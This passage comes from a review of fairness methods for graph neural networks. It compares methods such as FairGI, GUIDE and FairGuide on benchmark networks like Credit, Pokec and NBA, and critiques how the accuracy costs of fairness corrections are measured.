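The InFoRM penalty removed 94% of the bias on Credit but made the two groups less equal, which supports Song and colleagues' argument. GUIDE and GraphGini corrected the ratio between the groups but lowered AUC by three or four points on Income and Pokec-n. The journal version, *GraphGini* (2026), again reports large gains in individual fairness.

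The reductions in bias are harder to interpret, because a model can lower this score just by producing smaller numbers. This also undermines a proof in the 2024 paper that the bias is an upper limit on the Gini coefficient. Shrinking the outputs can make the bias arbitrarily small without changing the Gini coefficient.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, aim for standard demographic parity and equal opportunity. Individual fairness and parity can conflict when two groups are far apart under the similarity measure, so their method, FairGI, requires similar treatment only for similar people in the same group. To reduce differences between groups, it trains a second model to predict each person's sensitive attribute from the main model's internal representation, and trains the main model to make those predictions fail.

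These are their results for accuracy, the parity gap in percentage points, and the bias over all pairs. FairGNN is designed only for group fairness, and the uncorrected model is a graph attention network.

| | Pokec-n | NBA players | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.1%, 1.4, 881 | 70.8%, 11.9, 20.8 | 70.9%, 16.0, 35.3 |
| GUIDE | 69.5%, 3.0, 102 | 63.3%, 13.9, 19.8 | 62.0%, 13.9, 1.9 |
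| FairGNN | 69.9%, 0.9, 192 | 73.0%, 1.2, 18.5 | 73.4%, 3.9, 13.8 |
| FairGI | 68.9%, 0.6, 67 | 73.1%, 0.4, 0.1 | 74.1%, 3.8, 1.8 |

On Credit, GUIDE removed almost all the bias but left most of the parity gap. FairGI scored best on both measures on all three networks, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also had the smallest opportunity gaps, tying with FairGNN in one case.

The Credit result is less impressive when compared with a model that approves everyone. About 78% of the customers in the original data did not default. On a test sample with the same mix, such a model would be right 78% of the time, more often than any model in the table, and would have no parity gap and no bias. But it could not tell customers apart, and its AUC would be 0.5, while FairGI's is 0.69. Accuracy and two fairness scores are therefore not enough to judge a joint method.

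Wang, Chu and colleagues, in *Fair Graph U-Net* (2025), give individual fairness another meaning. Their model summarizes the network around each person by keeping only the most relevant nodes, and it keeps equal numbers from both groups. This pushes some nodes down the ranking. Choosing the same ranking every time would put the whole burden on the same few nodes, so the model draws at random from the balanced rankings, with probabilities that spread the burden. The individual measure is the largest loss that any node suffers. Here is the model with and without this step:

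| | German | Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Parity gap | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Largest individual loss | 0.11 → 0.05 | 0.13 → 0.06 | 0.06 → 0.03 |

Spreading the burden halved the largest loss and slightly widened the parity gap on two of the three networks. However, the measure only compares each node's position before and after the model balances the groups, and does not compare similar people with each other.

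Two methods from 2026 extend the idea to other tasks. *FairGC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) divides a network into clusters and requires each cluster to contain the groups in the same proportions as the whole network. It trains similar nodes to have similar representations and, like FairGI, uses a second model to hide the sensitive attribute. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues start from an ordinary table of people and build a network from the fairness requirements, linking people whose predictions should agree. Their method then spreads information along the links to bring those predictions closer.

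Their printed formula for violations of equalized odds is flawed because it adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates before taking the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. If a bank approves every man and refuses every woman, the two gaps are +1 and −1, and the bank gets a perfect score of 0.

All these methods define groups by attributes such as age, race or nationality, so their results do not show the trade-offs of combining individual fairness with parity between relational groups.

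### Which criteria imply which

An auditor who cannot apply every criterion has to consider the harm in question first. In the table, "neither" means that decisions can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other.

| First and second criterion | Does one imply the other? | Example that separates them | Harm that suits the first | Harm that suits the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity by gender; parity between relational groups | Neither | Companies A and B | Exclusion of women or men | Exclusion that depends on who supervises whom |
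| Parity in every cell; both parities above | The first implies the second | Company C | Exclusion of one combination, such as women who work for men | Broad exclusion, when data are scarce |
| Equalized odds; equal precision | Neither; with unequal base rates, both hold only if the people accepted are all qualified or all unqualified | Plans 1 and 2 | Errors that fall mostly on one group | Approval that is weaker evidence of merit in one group |
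| Demographic parity; visibility parity at one step | Neither | Eight applicants, with and without the tie between the groups | Exclusion of a group | Unexplained differences between acquaintances |
| Demographic parity; low Laplacian bias | Neither, but zero bias on a connected network implies parity | Two cliques | Exclusion of a group | Inconsistent treatment of similar people |
| Demographic parity; equal bias in each group (GUIDE) | Neither | Two cliques; eight applicants, where parity holds but one group has twice the bias | Exclusion of a group | Decisions that are more arbitrary for one group |
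| Equal link rates for every combination of groups; dyadic parity | The first implies the second | Pair scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 | Too few suggestions for one group | Segregation |
| Equal accuracy by degree; equal accuracy by gender | Neither | Six loan applicants | Worse predictions for isolated people | Worse predictions for women or men |

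## How well the accuracy costs have been measured

Many experiments on relational fairness compare a model's accuracy before and after a fairness correction. Researchers often treat the difference as the accuracy lost by making the model fairer, which is reasonable only if they started with a good model and scored both models against correct outcomes. The choice of network also matters, because several popular test networks contain no information about who knows whom.

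### When fairness must cost accuracy

In the first section's bank example, a perfect model approves 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. To equalize approval rates, the bank would have to change at least 20 of its 200 decisions, so its accuracy would fall to 90% at best. In general, for two groups of equal size, equalizing approval rates lowers a perfect model's accuracy by at least half the gap between the shares who qualify. Equal opportunity doesn't reduce a perfect model's accuracy, because the model already approves everyone who would repay.

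Parity can reduce accuracy much less when a model is uncertain. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approval is correct with probability p and refusal with probability 1 − p. Approving someone the bank would otherwise refuse therefore reduces the number of correct decisions by 1 − 2p on average. Suppose the bank approves 45 of 100 women and 55 of 100 men, then approves ten more women to close the gap. If each of the ten has a 45% chance of repaying, the bank loses an average of one correct decision in 200, or half a percentage point of accuracy. If each has a 10% chance, it loses four points.

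A model can also have slack, meaning that a better one is available. Too little training or a poor choice of model can cause this, and fixing it may improve both accuracy and fairness. Such a gain does not prove that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, since the best model without a fairness constraint might be even more accurate.

Biased records can make an improvement in accuracy look like a loss, as in the experiment with students' exams. If managers wrongly recorded 10 of 200 employees as undeserving, a model that was right about everyone would score 95%, while one that copied the managers' bias would score 100%. Random errors make differences in accuracy look smaller. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, a true loss of 5 percentage points appears as a loss of 4.

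### Where the networks come from

Six networks appear again and again in this research:

| | People | Ties | Sensitive attribute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank customers | Similar credit accounts | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card holders | Similar spending and payments | Age | Default |
| Bail | 18,876 US defendants released on bail | Similar criminal records and demographics | Race | Risk of violent crime |
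| Pokec-n, Pokec-z | 66,569 and 67,797 users of a Slovak social network | Friendships in 2012 | Region | Field of work |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | Twitter connections | Nationality | Salary above the median |

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built the first three networks from ordinary tables by linking people with similar records. They used these networks to test NIFTY, a method that aims to keep a person's prediction the same when the sensitive attribute changes. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, introduced the Pokec and NBA networks, which record ties people actually formed, to test their method FairGNN.

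A tie between two customers in the German dataset means only that their accounts are similar. The customers may never have met, so the network adds no independent social information, and researchers cannot use it to study disadvantages that come from people's social connections. The Bail dataset has the further problem that its ties depend partly on demographics, so they may give a model information about race even if it does not use race directly.

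The number of ties in a constructed network also depends on how similar two people must be to be linked. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,421,858 ties for Credit, while *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists 137,377. Two results reported for Credit may therefore come from very different networks.

Researchers still use these data, often without mentioning how the ties arose. The 2025 survey gives Bail as an example of a network where relational biases "arise naturally", and *Grad2Fair* (2026) calls both Bail and Credit real-world datasets. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), by contrast, describes building networks from tables as common practice and links each customer in the German dataset to the ten most similar ones.

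### Models that ignore the network

Qian and colleagues compared graph neural networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only each person's own features. Each entry gives accuracy, then the parity gap in percentage points. The graph convolutional network (GCN) has no fairness correction.

| | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4%, 7.3 | 71.5%, 36.7 | 69.8%, 1.8 | 70.4%, 4.8 |
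| Bail | 88.1%, 0.8 | 84.5%, 7.4 | 84.5%, 7.3 | 77.7%, 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9%, 2.3 | 73.6%, 11.5 | 73.4%, 4.4 | 73.5%, 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2%, 2.8 | 69.4%, 4.8 | 66.0%, 2.4 | 64.5%, 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4%, 6.6 | 70.2%, 7.8 | 65.7%, 5.8 | 65.6%, 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3%, 4.0 | 72.0%, 2.0 | 70.3%, 1.9 | 62.4%, 6.2 |

On the three constructed networks, the MLP was about as accurate as the GCN or more accurate, and its parity gap was much smaller. Much of the bias that fairness methods remove from these data therefore comes from using the constructed ties. On German, FairGNN's gap was 35 points smaller than the GCN's but only about 5 points smaller than the MLP's. FairGNN also had almost the same accuracy as approving everyone, which would be right 70% of the time and leave no gap.

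On the three Pokec and NBA networks, the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, so Qian and colleagues go too far in concluding that all six networks lack useful information. Dai and Wang had found an advantage of 5 to 8 points on the same three networks, along with larger parity gaps. Real ties seem to add both information and bias. But on Pokec-n, FairGNN was less accurate than the MLP and its parity gap was only 0.8 points smaller, so ignoring the network would have been a reasonable alternative.

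The same problem appears outside fairness research. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) found that a well-tuned MLP matched most graph neural networks on two Amazon and two Coauthor networks, the same four that Kang and colleagues used to test RawlsGCN. However, methods that used network ties were clearly better on two of three citation networks.

### Choosing which version to report

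Training produces many versions of a model, and researchers must choose one to report. Qian and colleagues tried different rules for making this choice with NIFTY on German. Choosing the fairest version above a minimum accuracy gave a parity gap of 2.6 points, while choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out data gave a gap of 8.2 points. Accuracy was 69.2% both times. They also found that Agarwal and colleagues had used one rule for NIFTY and another for FairGNN. On NBA, one common rule led to a version of FairGNN with no gaps, because it put every player in the same class.

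Their own rule selects the fairest version whose accuracy, AUC and F1 are all at least 90% of the best values reached during training. Applying it to every method makes comparisons more consistent. But the rule allows each score to fall by up to a tenth for any improvement in fairness, however small, so the measured loss of accuracy depends partly on the rule.

### Benchmarks since the critique

Qian and colleagues also built new versions of the constructed networks. For German, they removed 4,000 ties between good and bad credit risks and added 2,500 between customers of the same gender and risk. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. The network now helps prediction only because the researchers built it using the credit-risk labels that the GCN is meant to predict. It still contains no real relationships between customers.

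Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, tested ten methods on seven networks and concluded that improving fairness need not reduce accuracy. On Pokec-z, for example, the FairVGNN method raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.71 and cut the parity gap from 10.4 to 6.3 points. However, GCNs with no fairness correction had higher AUCs on the same network in other studies, 0.75 in Qian and colleagues' tests and 0.77 in Dai and Wang's. The gain in AUC may therefore reflect a weak starting model.

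Sasaki's 2025 benchmark combined eight methods with four types of graph neural network and three rules for when to stop training. On its three large knowledge graphs, which link people by relationships such as parent and child, more accurate combinations tended to have larger opportunity gaps, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.84. The correlation was −0.52 on Bail. On Pokec-n, it was 0.62 in a small sample and −0.04 in a larger one, so the size of the trade-off can depend on which part of a network researchers sample.

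Some of these costs were large. On the knowledge graph YAGO, a method that drops ties cut the parity gap from 24.4 to 12.5 points but lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 61.6%. Fairness methods can also widen the parity gap. On Wikidata, FairSIN increased it from 2.0 to 21.1 points while raising accuracy from 67.1% to 73.0%. The stopping rule alone accounted for 38% to 50% of the variation in fairness gaps on the constructed networks and knowledge graphs.

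On Credit, every method in Sasaki's standard comparison was between 78.0% and 78.6% accurate, barely better than approving everyone. With models this close to that baseline, a fairness correction can hardly reduce accuracy.

### Adding links on GitHub

In *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether new ties could make predictions fairer. They collected data on 32,132 users of the programming site GitHub and about 270,000 follower ties. A GCN predicted which users were popular, defined as having more than 35 followers. The groups were users in developed and developing countries.

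Their method, FairGuide, does not need to know what a later model will predict. It tries to make the network's communities less divided by group:

1. Sort users into provisional communities by their features.
2. Update each user's community by mixing in those of the people they are tied to.
3. Measure how unevenly the two groups are spread across communities.
4. Estimate how much each missing tie would reduce this unevenness, giving extra weight to ties between groups.
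5. Add 100 of the best ties, with some randomness, and repeat until the limit is reached.

On GitHub, each approach added 4% more ties:

| | F1 (out of 100) | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 78.6 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Random ties | 78.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Ties from an ordinary link predictor | 78.8 | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| FairGuide | 77.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

Random ties lowered F1 by 0.4 points for each point they removed from the parity gap, and FairGuide lowered it by 0.2. FairGuide did even better on Pokec-n, where it cut the parity gap from 8.5 to 1.3 points while F1 fell from 66.8 to 66.2.

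Lu and colleagues also prove that fairer communities limit the bias of later predictions, but the limit is loose. Even if communities are uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute and have a correlation of 0.9 with the predictions, the predictions can still have a correlation of up to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 with the sensitive attribute.

The GitHub outcome is a poor measure of merit because it is a count of ties. If users in developing countries have fewer followers because others rarely see their work, a model that accurately predicts their popularity reproduces that disadvantage, so a lower F1 is not clearly a drawback. If the new ties were real, they would also give some users more followers, but the test kept everyone's popularity label unchanged.

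### Different measures, different conclusions

Qian and colleagues' Sport network shows how much the choice of fairness measure can matter. It links 3,508 basketball and baseball players who follow one another on Twitter, and the task is to predict each player's sport. Using the network raised accuracy from 66.9% to 95.2%. Using it widened the parity gap between Black and white players from 30 to 81 points but narrowed the opportunity gap from 9.0 to 3.5 points.

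In these data, 92% of the white players and 7% of the Black players play baseball, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of 86 points. A model that satisfied parity could classify at most 57% of players correctly. This is a real trade-off, but correctly identifying a baseball player harms nobody, so the example is weak evidence of how much accuracy we would lose by making decisions fair.

Measures of individual fairness can also conflict. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE usually did best on the measures they were designed to improve. On Pokec-n, REDRESS raised the score for matching similarity rankings from 37 to 49, but its Lipschitz bias was about 35 times that of the uncorrected model. Coding mistakes also make results harder to interpret, as Oldenburg and colleagues showed when they reproduced MORAL.

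### Missing, false and changing ties

Accuracy can be a poor measure of how much missing ties matter. Guo and colleagues deleted half of the ties in four networks of documents. Two methods that use only ties lost almost 10 points of accuracy on average, but a graph attention network, which also uses features, lost only 1.5 points. Guo and colleagues did not measure how the deletions affected fairness.

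A relational audit can be more sensitive to missing ties, because they put people in the wrong group. Suppose 100 women know no man, and a bank approves 20 of them. Another 100 women each know two men, and the bank approves 60. If the data lack a random half of all ties, about 25 women in the second group will appear to know no man. The measured gap in approval rates then shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 32, although the bank's decisions have not changed.

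False ties can instead move people out of a group. For example, an employer could list a woman as a team's second manager only on paper, and every woman on that team would then leave the group with only male managers. The random ties in Lu and colleagues' study are a rough test of how false ties affect predictions. They reduced the parity gap on GitHub, but on Pokec-n the gap rose from 8.5 to 9.2 points, a change small enough to be chance.

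People may also change their ties in response to a system. The credit-scoring model by Wei and others predicts that people will associate more with those like themselves. Lu and colleagues limit the number of new ties because users are unlikely to accept many suggestions, but their test assumes that users accept every added tie. If half of a service's suggestions cross between groups, and users accept 10% of these and 30% of the others, only a quarter of the new ties will cross between groups. A single snapshot of a network, such as Pokec, cannot show these responses.

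### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test needs ties that people actually formed, real decisions about those people, and outcomes that the suspected bias did not produce. FairPSL's simulations provided unbiased outcomes, but the ties and decisions were artificial. The Credit dataset records whether people defaulted, but has no real ties. Pokec has real friendships, but its task is to predict people's field of work, which is not a decision about them.

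The NBA data come closest, with real Twitter ties, salaries that teams agreed to pay, and each player's performance statistics from the 2016–17 season. Existing tests use salary as the correct answer for a model to predict. A better test would treat salary as the decision and check whether equally good players earn less because of their ties. With only 403 players, the test could detect only large differences, and Twitter ties may have little to do with pay.

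Lending would be a more useful setting. A lender that already uses data on applicants' contacts could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and record whether they repay. This would reveal mistaken refusals, which ordinary loan records don't show. The lender should record applicants' ties before and after its decisions, and compare any corrected model with one that ignores ties and with approving everyone. Some of these loans would go unpaid, so the lender would have to weigh the sample size against the losses.
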